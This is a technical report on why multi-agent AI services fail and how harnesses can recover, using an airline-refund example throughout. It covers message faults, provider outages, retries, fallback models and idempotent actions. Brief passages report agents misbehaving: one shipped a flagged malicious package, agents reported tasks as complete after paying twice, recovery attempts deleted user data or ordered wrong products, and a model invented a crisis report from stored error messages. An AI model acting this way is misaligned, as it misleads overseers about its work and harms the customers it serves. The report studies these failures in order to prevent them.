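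Some agents noticed a problem but didn't act on it. A shopping agent saw that a warehouse record contradicted a merchant's claim to be out of stock, but still abandoned the purchase. In a software release, a security agent flagged a malicious package and the release agent shipped it anyway. Shekkizhar and colleagues used automated tagging, with human checks of the important cases, and claim only that these failures occur, not how often. Still, the absence of any independent check across so many runs suggests that a service shouldn't let agents decide whether to verify information.

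### Deliberately damaged messages

Messages also go wrong in transit. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 29,000 runs to study the effects. They used fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors to see how a system copes. Their software intercepted messages between agents and removed, delayed, shortened or altered them, leaving the models and tools unchanged. The 100 tasks came from online shopping, site administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work.

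They damaged messages at three points:

- An action request carries an instruction or tool request to the agent that will do the work.
- An observation brings back what a tool or website returned.
- An evidence handoff passes the finished findings to the agent that verifies them or decides.

Each task ran under three topologies. In the sequential one, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a decision agent. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor delegates to the worker and judges the evidence itself. The third, which Zhou and colleagues call flat, is the sequential chain with an added link that carries a second copy of the worker's evidence directly to the decision agent. Despite the name, its agents are not equal peers.

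Of the faults scheduled in the main experiment, 15,882 reached their targets. Of these, 89.4% had a recorded effect on a later agent or on the workflow, and 80.2% of the runs failed. Every one of these runs had a fault, so 80.2% is not the failure rate to expect in normal service. Still, 1,457 runs succeeded after a fault had visibly disturbed them.

Of 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal, and this proportion depended heavily on the type of fault.

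| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence delivered only in part | 76.2% |
| Evidence with altered content | 26.3% |
| Old evidence delivered again | 10.0% |
| Lost action request | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

A shortened message is harder to detect than a missing one, which leaves an agent waiting in a way ordinary software can notice. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a well-formed message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The answer in the message was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task required evidence. The silent rate therefore includes some unsupported answers as well as wrong ones.

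Under faults, the flat topology succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the sequential topology and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. The flat topology did better because it has a second path to the evidence. When Zhou and colleagues removed the evidence handoff, its success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the others', because the direct link still delivered a good copy. When they damaged an action request or an observation, the difference was below 0.7 points, because the worker had not yet produced the evidence and both paths depended on the same damaged information.

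The overall gap also depends on which faults were tested. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the evidence handoff, where the flat topology has its extra link. A service that mostly lost action requests would gain almost nothing from that link.

Losing an observation did less harm if the worker could make another. In the site-administration tasks, the worker was still using tools when the observation disappeared. Of 110 such runs with one model in the sequential and hierarchical topologies, 82 received a later table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 that received no later table failed. When an evidence handoff was lost, tool use had already ended, and every comparable run in these two topologies failed.

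Changing the topology also helped far more than changing the model. On 1,408 faulted cases common to all the setups, switching to the flat topology recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching the model recovered 0.2% to 4.5%. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and two smaller Qwen models, so the experiment does not show how much a leading 2026 model would recover, though even a stronger model could not use evidence it never received.

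The second path barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of comparable runs with the sequential topology and 16.6% with the flat one. Because the flat topology prevented so many other failures, silent ones made up more than half of those that remained.

### Typed messages

A typed message has named fields with fixed kinds of content, which ordinary code can check before the next agent reads it. Sun and colleagues describe a blocked action with four fields, and the refund's first handoff could have used them:

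- Status: blocked
- Unmet condition: the outbound flight has been flown, so an agent may not cancel
- Who can resolve it: airline staff
- What to do meanwhile: transfer the customer

If the harness copies these fields unchanged into every later message, the payment agent receives them however short the summary becomes. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, compression that preserved such a structure damaged 27.8% of handoffs, compared with 97.2% without it, and led to no forbidden actions. Restoring the status field alone cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the unmet condition left it at 73.4%.

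Explicit wording helps even in free text. Wang, Goyal and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini revealed private information in 35 of 48 cases when told in the message to use discretion, but in only 2 of 48 when told that the information was confidential.

*Maat* (2026) describes software that enforces this kind of contract at each handoff. The software checks that required fields are present and that names and other entities match those in earlier messages. These checks would catch a shortened message or a changed booking number.

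A format check cannot catch a field with the right format and the wrong value. If a lookup agent wrongly sets a refund's status to "not blocked", the field will pass every later format check. Wang, Goyal and colleagues attached to each fact a list of who was allowed to see it. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked nothing in 48 cases each. With 30% of the lists wrong, they leaked in 11 and 15 cases respectively, and with the permissions reversed, in 44 and 38.

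Typed messages also fail when they have no field for the condition that matters. Cemri and colleagues observed breakdowns among agents that already shared a framework. They argue that standard message formats are not enough because an agent must also work out what the others need to know.

### Source evidence

Sending the evidence along with the conclusion lets a later agent find what the writer overlooked. The claims agent would attach the booking record and the relevant policy clause to its decision, or link to them. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* recommends storing the full record separately and letting each agent that writes a summary consult it. This takes storage but doesn't fill the context of the agent doing the task. If the record is unavailable, a longer summary is the next best choice, and more elaborate instructions to the writer are no substitute.

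Evidence is useful only if someone examines it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential team that gave a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. Privacy can also prevent agents from sharing evidence, since an agent working for another company may have no right to send that company's documents.

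Even careful reading fails if the evidence itself is false. If a stale database reports that a cancelled flight is running, for example, the trace looks just as it would if the flight were running. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a checker that reads only the record must give the same verdict on two runs with identical records, so it will misjudge one of them if only one has gone wrong. Adding more checkers of the same record doesn't help.

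### Independent re-acquisition

The solution is to fetch the evidence again from outside the record. Before paying, the refund harness could query the booking system instead of relying on what three agents passed along. Zhou and colleagues tested a version in which software checked the evidence and fetched it again only if something was missing or inconsistent. Success rose from 55.6% to 100% when evidence was only partly delivered, and from 50% to 100% when it was attached to the wrong item. In fault-free runs, the workflow also made 13% to 15% fewer web requests than it did when fetching every time.

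Re-acquiring corrupted evidence helps only if the new copy travels by a path that the fault hasn't reached. In a test with 18 runs per condition, re-acquisition rescued all the sequential runs when only the first delivery was corrupted, and none when the replacement was corrupted in the same way. The flat topology survived corruption of the replacement through its direct link, but failed in all 18 runs when the corruption reached every path. Forwarding the same corrupted evidence again did not help.

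A fresh query can restore facts but not the rule for acting on them. The payment agent could learn from the booking system that the outbound flight has been flown and still pay, because its instructions never mentioned partly flown trips. The service therefore has to combine the query with a blocked status or a copy of the policy. Some conditions aren't recorded in any outside system. For example, if a customer agreed to a refund only on condition that she kept her return flight, the harness has to preserve her words or ask her again.

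## When the model service, a tool or the network fails

Fetching evidence again helps only if the system that holds it responds. An agent service depends on a model provider, several tools and the network between them, and any of these can fail even when the agent has made no mistake. The harness can detect most of these faults because it receives an error code, an unreadable reply or no reply. Web services report errors with three-digit HTTP status codes. Codes starting with 5 mean the server failed, and most codes starting with 4 mean it refused the request.

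| Fault | What the harness receives | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | Code 500 or 503, or no connection | Retry briefly, then try another route |
| Overload or rate limit | Code 429 or 503 | Wait, for as long as the server asks if it gives a time |
| Timeout | Code 408 or 504, or silence | Retry only if repeating the call is safe |
| Malformed response | Cut-off data, or an error page in place of a booking record | Reject the reply and give the agent an explicit error |
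| Changed tool interface | Usually code 400, "unknown argument" | Correct the call and alert an engineer |

A rate limit caps how many requests or how much text a client may send per minute. Timeouts need the most care because it is unclear whether the tool did the work. A refund that timed out may still have gone through, so the harness could pay the customer twice if it tries again.

### How often model services fail, and why

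The most detailed account from inside a provider comes from Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies all 156 severe incidents that occurred between April and June 2025 on a platform that runs AI models for customers. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and generates its output. Of these engine failures, 40% were timeouts and 29% came from exhausted memory or other resources. Another 20% of the incidents came from infrastructure, such as faulty machines, and 16% from misconfigured models, mostly because of wrong or missing headers (the labels that travel with a request).

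Code 500 appeared in 74% of the incidents and the rate-limit code 429 in only 3%. But a customer exceeding an agreed limit is not a severe incident for the provider, so an airline may see far more refusals than the 3% suggests. In an earlier Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), infrastructure was the main cause of incidents. Ranganathan and colleagues count the engine separately from infrastructure, which may explain part of the difference.

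Many of the incidents lasted far too long for retries to help. A quarter of those in April took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49. In nearly half of all cases, the engineers only watched until the problem passed.

Running an open model on one's own machines replaces these outages with other problems. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, examined 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on GitHub. The program crashed in 61% of them. Faults in the surrounding software and hardware, most often incompatible library versions, caused about 45% of the failures, and users' configuration mistakes caused another quarter. People tend to file such reports while setting a model up, so the figures show what goes wrong more than how often a working installation fails.

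Providers of hosted models publish their own uptime figures. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% for the Claude API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, over the 90 days to June 10, 2026, which corresponds to about 18 hours of downtime. By August 26, the reported figure was 99.46%, or about 12 hours. OpenAI reported 99.99% for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026, which would be 13 minutes in 90 days, but warned that this is an average over all models, customer tiers and error types, and that individual customers' availability may differ. The reporting periods also differ, so these figures are not a basis for ranking the two companies.

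A service can also have many interruptions despite high average uptime. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months. Anthropic's status page listed incidents on 10 of the 14 days from August 12 to 25, though many affected only certain models or logging in.

The providers' explanations show that a model service depends on many other systems. On July 23, OpenAI's services had errors for almost seven hours (OpenAI, 2026). A supplier's maintenance system had removed network routes it was not supposed to touch, and after the first recovery the supplier's automatic protection against traffic floods began dropping legitimate requests. Two days later, OpenAI released a configuration that did not match the version of an internal service (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers rolled it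 back, but a bug in the deployment system let an automatic process install it again, and the service failed a second time.

Tools also have long outages. Anthropic (2026) reported that the mail, calendar and search tools that connect Claude to Microsoft 365 were down for more than 24 hours in November because of a fault at Microsoft. An agent that needed a customer's email would have been stuck for a day even though the model was working.

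### Availability in series and in parallel

If a refund needs the model, the booking system and the payment system, the series rule applies to their availabilities too. Three services at 99.9% each give 0.999³, or about 99.7%, if they fail independently. Ten such services give about 99.0%, so each tool that a task requires lowers the maximum availability of the whole service.

Two providers that can replace each other are in parallel, so the service is down only when both are. If each is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, which gives 99.99% availability. Suppose instead that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a cloud company that both rely on. The shared outages take up 0.1% of the time, and the remaining 0.9% for each provider overlaps by chance 0.009 × 0.009 of the time, or about 0.008%.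 Availability falls to about 99.89%, and total downtime is about eleven times as long as it would be if all failures were independent. Both calculations assume that switching between providers is instant and always works.

Uptime measures how likely a service is to be working at a given moment, but an agent needs the service for its whole run. Suppose a provider has 12 hours of downtime in 90 days (2,160 hours), spread over 20 separate outages. An outage affects a run if the run starts during the outage or the outage starts during the run. The chance of this is about 0.6% for a two-minute refund chat, which is close to the share of time the service is down. For an eight-hour coding task, it is (12 + 20 × 8) / 2,160, or about 8%. Frequent short outages can therefore interrupt many long runs while doing little harm to a chat service.

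### What agents do without help

A foundation model can read an error message and change its plan, which a conventional program cannot do unless a programmer foresaw the error. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how well this works in 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, a single tool call went wrong. Kraishan recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem and whether the task ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for the trials with faults.

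| Fault | Agent treated it as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Of these faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered the chance of reaching the normal end state. The score for wrong values is only partly reassuring because it covers what the agent changed, not what it told the user. Models with an extra reasoning phase detected fewer faults than their counterparts without one and recovered no more often. Adding an instruction to check every tool result made no difference in the one pair of models tested with it.

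Faults that persist do far more damage. Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, injected mostly permanent faults into the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its score than a 20-billion-parameter one. The larger model still completed 91.1% of its runs under faults, so most low scores came from runs that finished rather than crashed. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found a similar result when they tested five agents against twelve types of tool fault. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77, and agents usually failed by confidently using a wrong tool result.

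Simple repair rules have the same limit. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), agents using these rules recovered from about half of the timeouts and half of the interface changes, but completed no task under persistent rate limiting. They also broke the task's policy more often when an interface had changed, apparently because they overcorrected.

Agents are also poor at deciding whether to retry. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) classifies tool errors by how the agent should respond. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct the call if the error message identifies a bad value, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. When a temporary error arrived as an ordinary tool result, five of the six open models tested, which had 7 to 35 billion parameters, repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

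The harness can help an agent recover from a failed call by adding a note about the error. Woo and colleagues used software to identify the kind of error and add a note saying, for example, that the failure was temporary and the same call should now work. When the note was in a new user message after the failed call, success on one benchmark's explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. On Kraishan's tasks there was no measurable gain. The harness often knows the exact error code, and results were better still in a version of the test where it passed on the exact kind of fault.

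All these experiments used small, open or older models, so leading models in late 2026 may well handle readable messages better. But no model can restore an unavailable tool or detect a fault that the tool's reply does not show.

### Changed interfaces and malformed replies

Suppose the airline's booking system renames the field "booking number" to "reservation ID". The tool rejects the next call because it contains an unknown argument, and the agent can usually work out the new name from the error message or an updated tool description. But it will have to do this in every run, taking about two extra steps each time, until someone updates the description in the context. The harness should therefore count these errors across runs and alert an engineer after the first few.

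An interface can also change without producing any error. If the payment tool starts to expect cents instead of dollars, a call meant to refund $640 still has the right format but refunds $6.40. Operators can guard against this by pinning the version of each tool and running a few known calls against a new version before agents may use it. After the July 25 outage, OpenAI plans to take the same precaution by checking each configuration against the version of the service that must support it.

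The harness can check replies as well as calls. A booking record should have a passenger count, a fare in a plausible range and a status from a short list. If the reply is an error page or stops halfway, the harness should replace it with a plain message that the lookup failed. This turns a fault that agents in Kraishan's trials missed 41% of the time into one they missed only about 9% of the time. It also keeps the error page out of the context, where a model may treat it as source material. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an incident in which a model turned stored error messages into a made-up report of a crisis at another company.

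### Deadlines

A deadline is the time after which a result is no longer useful. Suppose the airline wants every customer message answered within 60 seconds. The model takes 25 seconds to choose a tool call. The harness reserves 5 seconds for a closing message and sends the tool call with a deadline 30 seconds away. The booking tool spends 4 seconds on checks and passes the same deadline to the database, which now has 26 seconds. Any service that cannot finish in the time left should refuse the request at once. If each service used its own 60-second limit instead, the database could still be working on the request long after the customer had seen an error.

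A time limit for the model itself is hard to choose because a long answer and a dead connection look the same until text arrives. On Microsoft's platform, some long requests produced a 408 timeout at the front end, although the engine behind it later finished successfully. Repeating such a request is useless if the answer is too long for the limit. With streaming, the provider sends each piece of text as the model produces it, so the harness can limit the gap between pieces instead of the total time. After Microsoft's engineers introduced streaming and similar measures, one customer's timeout errors fell from 2.72% of requests to 0.47% in a month. Ranganathan and colleagues report similar improvements for other customers but give no numbers.

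### Retries

A retry helps when a fault is likely to pass within seconds. It does harm when the fault is overload, because it adds to the load. Exponential backoff reduces the harm by doubling the longest possible wait after each failure, and a random delay, called jitter, spreads the retries out. Before retry number k, the harness waits for a random time between zero and

min(c, b × 2^(k−1))

where b is the initial limit and c the maximum. With b = 1 second and c = 30 seconds, the first four waits are at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Without the random part, a thousand chats that failed at the same moment would all come back at the same moment and fail again.

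Pandey and Singh (2026), who work for a company that routes requests between model providers, ran a test with 100 simultaneous conversations in *ContinuityBench*. When the main provider failed, their software switched to a second one with a strict rate limit and retried refused requests at fixed intervals. The retries alone kept the traffic above the limit, so the second provider never became usable. Exponential backoff with jitter solved the problem.

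Retries multiply when several layers make them independently. Suppose the booking database is overloaded and requests reach it through three layers: the harness, the server that runs the booking tool, and the software library that the server uses to contact the database. Each layer makes up to three attempts.

1. The harness calls the tool server once.
2. The tool server calls the library three times before it gives up.
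3. The library contacts the database three times on each of these calls, which makes nine.
4. The harness tries twice more, with the same result each time, which makes 27.

One lookup has become 27 queries to an already overloaded database. In general, if each of L layers makes a attempts, they produce a^L calls.

The agent can add another layer of retries. It receives an error after the 27th query, and if it calls the tool twice more, the total is 81. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults. Most of these calls had different arguments, and fewer than 2% of trials contained three identical ones, so a harness that blocks only identical calls would miss nearly all of them. Each attempt also requires another model call and adds another error message to the context. Some frameworks add a layer of retries by default or as an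 option. Woo and colleagues mention a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, each time instructing the model to reflect on the error.

The remedy is to let only one layer retry and have the others pass the error on. The retrying layer should mark the error as final, for instance with the message "Booking system unavailable. Already retried. Do not call again before 14:05." It also needs a retry budget, which limits retries to a share of normal traffic. If the budget is 10%, a thousand lookups cause at most 1,100 queries during a complete outage, instead of 27,000.

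### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. It is a small program between the harness and the service, with three states:

- While the breaker is closed, calls pass through and it counts failures.
- If, for example, more than half of the last 20 calls fail, it opens and refuses every call immediately, without contacting the service.
- After perhaps 30 seconds it becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If not, it stays open for another 30 seconds.

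ChatGPT users may have encountered a circuit breaker on July 25. The Next Web reported that a 503 error that day carried an internal label ending in "circuit_open".

All of an agent service's runs should share one breaker for each tool and provider. With a separate breaker for each run, every new refund chat would go through several timeouts before its own breaker opened. A breaker replaces slow, costly failures with fast ones, but the agent then has to do without the tool, and Kraishan's agents recovered least often in that condition. The service therefore also needs another way to do the task, or a decision about what to do if there is none.

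### Falling back to another model

The safest replacement for an unavailable model is the same model at another endpoint (an address at which a model is available). In the Microsoft study, 96% of severe incidents affected a single endpoint, so a second one would often have worked, but engineers resolved fewer than 5% of the incidents by redirecting traffic. Claude models are also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each of which has its own entry on Anthropic's status page.

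Falling back to another model from the same provider helps when one model is overloaded, but not when something the models share fails. *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an outage on April 28 that produced authentication errors for over an hour. When the service cannot check a customer's credentials, switching models does not help. Only switching to another provider does, and that requires the largest change.

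The conversation must move to the new model too. In Pandey and Singh's main experiment, the second provider received either the whole conversation or only the customer's latest message. The replacement model correctly recalled an earlier fact in 99.2% of 750 switches when it received the whole conversation, but almost never when it received only the latest message. This comparison matters for services that leave the history on the first provider's servers. It exaggerates the problem for a service like the refund agent, whose harness already sends the full history with every call. The test measured whether the new model remembered a fact, but not whether it then acted correctly.

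It is harder to keep an agent acting correctly after a switch to another model. Software can translate the format of messages and tool descriptions from one provider to another, but instructions tuned for one model may work less well on the next. In Kraishan's trials, DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of its tool calls as ordinary text, so the harness never carried them out. Models also differed in consistency, with two fault-free runs ending in the same state 84.4% of the time for one Claude model and 41.7% for three others.

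The replacement may not behave as it did in its own tests, because it continues from a history that another model wrote. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) measured this in web shopping. When each model worked from its own history, one with 27 billion parameters wrote search queries of about 8 words, and one with 4 billion wrote queries of about 4 words. When the larger model took over the smaller one's history, its query length moved almost halfway toward the smaller model's. There was no such shift when the smaller model took over the larger one's history. A fair test of a fallback model therefore starts partway through conversations that the main model began.

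Using a fallback model thus keeps the service available but lowers its accuracy, and the airline can calculate whether this is worthwhile. Suppose the main model handles 95% of refunds correctly and the fallback 85%. During an outage, the fallback would handle 85 of every 100 refunds correctly and on time, and get 15 wrong. If the same refunds waited for the main model, 95 would be correct but late, and 5 would be wrong. If a wrong refund costs the airline c and delaying a correct one costs d, using the fallback costs 15c and waiting costs 95d + 5c. The fallback is worth using only if 10c is less than 95d, which means a wrong refund must cost less than 9.5 times as much as a late one. Wrong answers about baggage probably meet this condition, but for payments the airline may prefer to wait.

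### Reduced service

AWS advises builders to keep part of an agent's functions working when conditions are bad, so the airline must decide in advance what its agent will do if each dependency fails. If the main model is down, the fallback model can answer questions and collect booking numbers but has no access to the cancellation tool. If the payment system is down, the agent can still work out what the customer is owed, obtain consent and queue the refund. If flight status is unavailable, the agent has no basis for a decision, so a person must take over. If no model is available, an ordinary web form can record the request.

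Customers need to know which of these is happening. When purchases on Claude's website failed for an hour and a half on November 14, Anthropic told customers that it was now applying delayed payments and that they did not need to pay again. Without such a message, people repeat the request, adding another layer of retries. The harness must also check each queued refund again before paying it, because the customer may have accepted another flight by then.

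## Saving progress and avoiding repeated actions

The harness can also fail. Suppose it sends the payment system a request to refund a customer $640, the money goes out, and the process running the harness crashes before it saves the reply. The trace now ends with the customer's consent. If a new process continues from there, it pays a second $640. If it instead treats the payment as complete, this customer gets the correct amount, but a customer whose run crashed just before the request was sent gets nothing. The two traces look the same, so no rule based on the trace alone can handle both cases correctly.

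### Replaying the log

Durable execution is a way of running a program so that it can continue after a crash. For the refund it works as follows:

1. After each model call, the harness saves the output in a database outside its own process, and only then acts on it.
2. After each tool call, it saves the result in the same log.
3. After a crash, a new process runs the task from the beginning. Wherever the log holds an output or a result, the process uses that instead of calling the model or the tool.
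4. At the first step missing from the log, it starts making real calls again.

Many harnesses also save checkpoints, which record a run's progress. A new process can load the latest checkpoint and resume the run without replaying every step.

The new process has to reuse the saved model outputs because re-running an agent's task samples a different output, as *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes. Suppose the model wrote step 7 again and this time offered an $840 voucher. The next entry in the log is the customer's "yes", which would now count as agreement to an offer she never saw.

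Replay avoids repeating a step only if the log records that the step finished. In the example, the payment is the first step missing from the log, so the new process would make the payment again.

Some agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build harnesses, do not reliably protect finished steps either. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five in the versions current in July 2026. CrewAI's documentation promised to resume "without re-running completed work", but after a crash in the second step it ran the first step again. The saved state looked correct afterwards, so a developer reading it would not have noticed that a card had been charged twice. LangGraph repeated completed work after a crash, even though the result was in storage, but not when a run paused for human approval. LlamaIndex Workflows can also repeat work, but its documentation tells developers to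 make that work safe to repeat. Pydantic-graph could not resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step, so it repeated nothing.

Khan also found that LangGraph performed an approved action twice in each of ten trials when two processes resumed the same paused run at once. When a person returned to an approval request they had already answered and gave a different answer, LangGraph reused the first one in all 80 runs with two Claude models. These tests show that those versions have these faults, but they don't measure how often real services run into them. A wider survey of 12 frameworks in *ACRFence* (2026) found none that guarantees that a tool call's side effects happen exactly once.

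### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Setting a booking's status to "cancelled" is idempotent, but sending $640 is not. To make the payment safe to repeat, the harness creates a unique label for it, called an idempotency key, saves the key and sends it with the request. The payment system acts on each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so after a crash the new process can resend the request with the same key.

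*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured the effect of idempotency keys in simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. At first, only billing and one social network accepted keys. When Li changed the services so that every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted one, agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with faults, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In every episode that still had a duplicate, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried, for example by adding "-retry1".

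Changed keys may be a bigger problem for agents that write code. Such an agent can put several actions in one block of code, and if the block fails halfway, the agent rewrites it and runs it again. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 143 recorded cases in which part of a block had taken effect. In 30 of them, or about a quarter after weighting for the sampling method, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, and the others deleted the user's data or took a new, wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the cases involved shopping tasks and older or small models.

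In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov required a small model to label each action. This did not measurably reduce the harm, because the model gave the same action a new label when it rewrote the code. They also considered deriving the key from the content of the call. Such a key would have caught every harmful action in only 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, and in 30 cases it would also have matched actions that the task required. The airline would have the same problem if it owed a customer two $200 certificates for two cancelled flights and issued them with identical calls. It is safer for the harness to create one key for each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry, as Li recommends.

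### Recording the intention first

After a crash, the harness can resend a refund request only if it has a record of starting one. So before it sends a request, it saves an entry with the amount, the booking and the key, and it marks the entry complete when the payment system replies. If a new process finds an incomplete entry, it checks the payment system for the refund. If the refund exists, the process records it and moves on. If not, it sends the request again with the same key. If the payment system gives no clear answer, the entry stays open and a person takes over.

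Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built a harness with all these safeguards and crashed it at chosen points. It repeated none of the actions in 200 crash and replay cases, while simpler versions repeated 117. Xu then removed parts of the harness to see what each contributed:

- Without the entries for intended and completed actions, there were still no duplicates, but the harness had no record of any of the 170 actions that had taken effect, and it recovered in 200 of 300 cases instead of all 300.
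- With the entries but without the query, it could not tell after any of 100 crashes whether the action had happened.

The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the version without safeguards. Xu used saved model responses, so the trials included no waiting for a model. The slowdown would matter much less in a service where each model call takes seconds. Failure to save evidence was a more serious problem. The harness did not mark an action complete without saved evidence, which left 75 of 100 such cases unresolved. All the trials ran on single machines with a simulated outside system.

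### Undoing actions and holding them back

Some tasks fail after several actions have succeeded. Suppose the harness has cancelled the booking and issued the certificate, but the payment system then rejects the refund because the card has expired. The harness can handle this failure if the task is set up as a saga, a sequence of actions each paired with a compensating action that offsets it. When a later action fails, the harness runs the compensating actions in reverse order, so here it would void the certificate and then reinstate the booking. Wang and colleagues warn that compensation can itself fail. In this example, the harness might be unable to reinstate the booking because the airline has already sold the seats.

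Sagas can't undo a sent email, so *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a delay on actions that can't be reversed. When an agent books a holiday, the software reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately but holds the confirmation email until all the reservations have succeeded. If the flight reservation fails, the software cancels the others and discards the email.

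On customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks with no duplicates or leftovers. Most alternatives, including sagas alone, achieved 7% or less. Replaying from checkpoints achieved 53%, which is no real difference from Atomix with only 30 tasks per method. The two methods differed more in 500 trials where an email should not have gone out. Atomix sent none, while checkpoint replay sent 200 and sagas alone sent 400. But Atomix sent 300 when the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, so the method depends on someone classifying every tool correctly.

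Other systems treat a whole task as a transaction, a group of actions that either all take effect or none do. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds external actions until its software has checked the whole task. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction for agents in which the harness rolls back or compensates for the intermediate effects of a failed task. Such features are still rare. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) offered any way to roll back.

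Changes to files are easier to undo than bookings. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) saves the agent's context and working files at every model call, so an agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering assignments, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Rewinding the context but not the files gave a success rate of 43.9%, which is worse than not rewinding at all. In that case, the agent's context was from an earlier point, but the files still contained its later changes.

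The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. In the main test, the agent learned after each submission which requirement it had failed first. Few real services can give such feedback. AgentRewind cannot undo anything outside the working files, such as a call to a payment system.

### Irreversible actions without a key

Suppose the payment system accepts no keys and the airline cannot recall a refund. A request times out, and a query shows no refund. The request may be lost or still on its way, and queries cannot distinguish the two cases until it arrives. Li proves that no check made before resending can rule out both a missed refund and a double one. To guarantee that the customer is paid when the request is lost, the harness must eventually resend it. If the original arrives after that, the customer receives two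 refunds.

In Li's tests, leading models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when it had already happened and only the reply was missing, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way. Waiting before checking helps if the longest possible delay is known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to exactly one action in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved this in only 84%. A network can also deliver one request twice, and the agent cannot prevent the resulting duplicate without an idempotency key.

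Logs, queries and sagas therefore cannot guarantee exactly one refund in this situation, and neither can approval beforehand, because the uncertainty arises after the request is sent. The airline has to choose between never resending, which leaves some customers unpaid until they complain, and resending, which pays some customers twice. It may not learn about the double payments from the agent, because in 90% of Li's episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

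A person with access to the bank's records may be able to tell whether an action went through. In Li's tests, agents duplicated actions in about 30% of episodes when they could check this themselves, but in only 13% when they couldn't, because they then usually asked a person. However, the simulated person always knew what had happened, and real staff might not.

A task with two irreversible actions can also be left half done if the first succeeds and the second keeps failing. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software on the agent's side cannot prevent this, because the two outside systems would have to coordinate their actions.

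### When the platform stops the process

Many interruptions are planned. Companies usually run agents in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs, on platforms such as Docker and Kubernetes. These platforms routinely stop and replace containers, for instance to install an update. Replacing a container deletes anything stored only inside it, but agent frameworks rely on conversations and paused runs being preserved.

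Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) studied this mismatch in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*. They compared LangGraph's documentation with that of Docker, Docker Compose and Kubernetes. A language model proposed 45 conflicts, which the researchers checked and merged into 14 "operational contracts", guarantees that a deployment must provide for the agent to survive ordinary platform events. They also examined the code and configuration of 433 open-source agent systems. At least one contract applied to 75.5% of the systems, and the researchers could judge ten of the contracts from files alone.

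| What the deployment must ensure | Systems judged | Systems that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Saved state survives a restart | 265 | 99 (37.4%) |
| Saved state survives replacement of the container | 265 | 110 (41.5%) |
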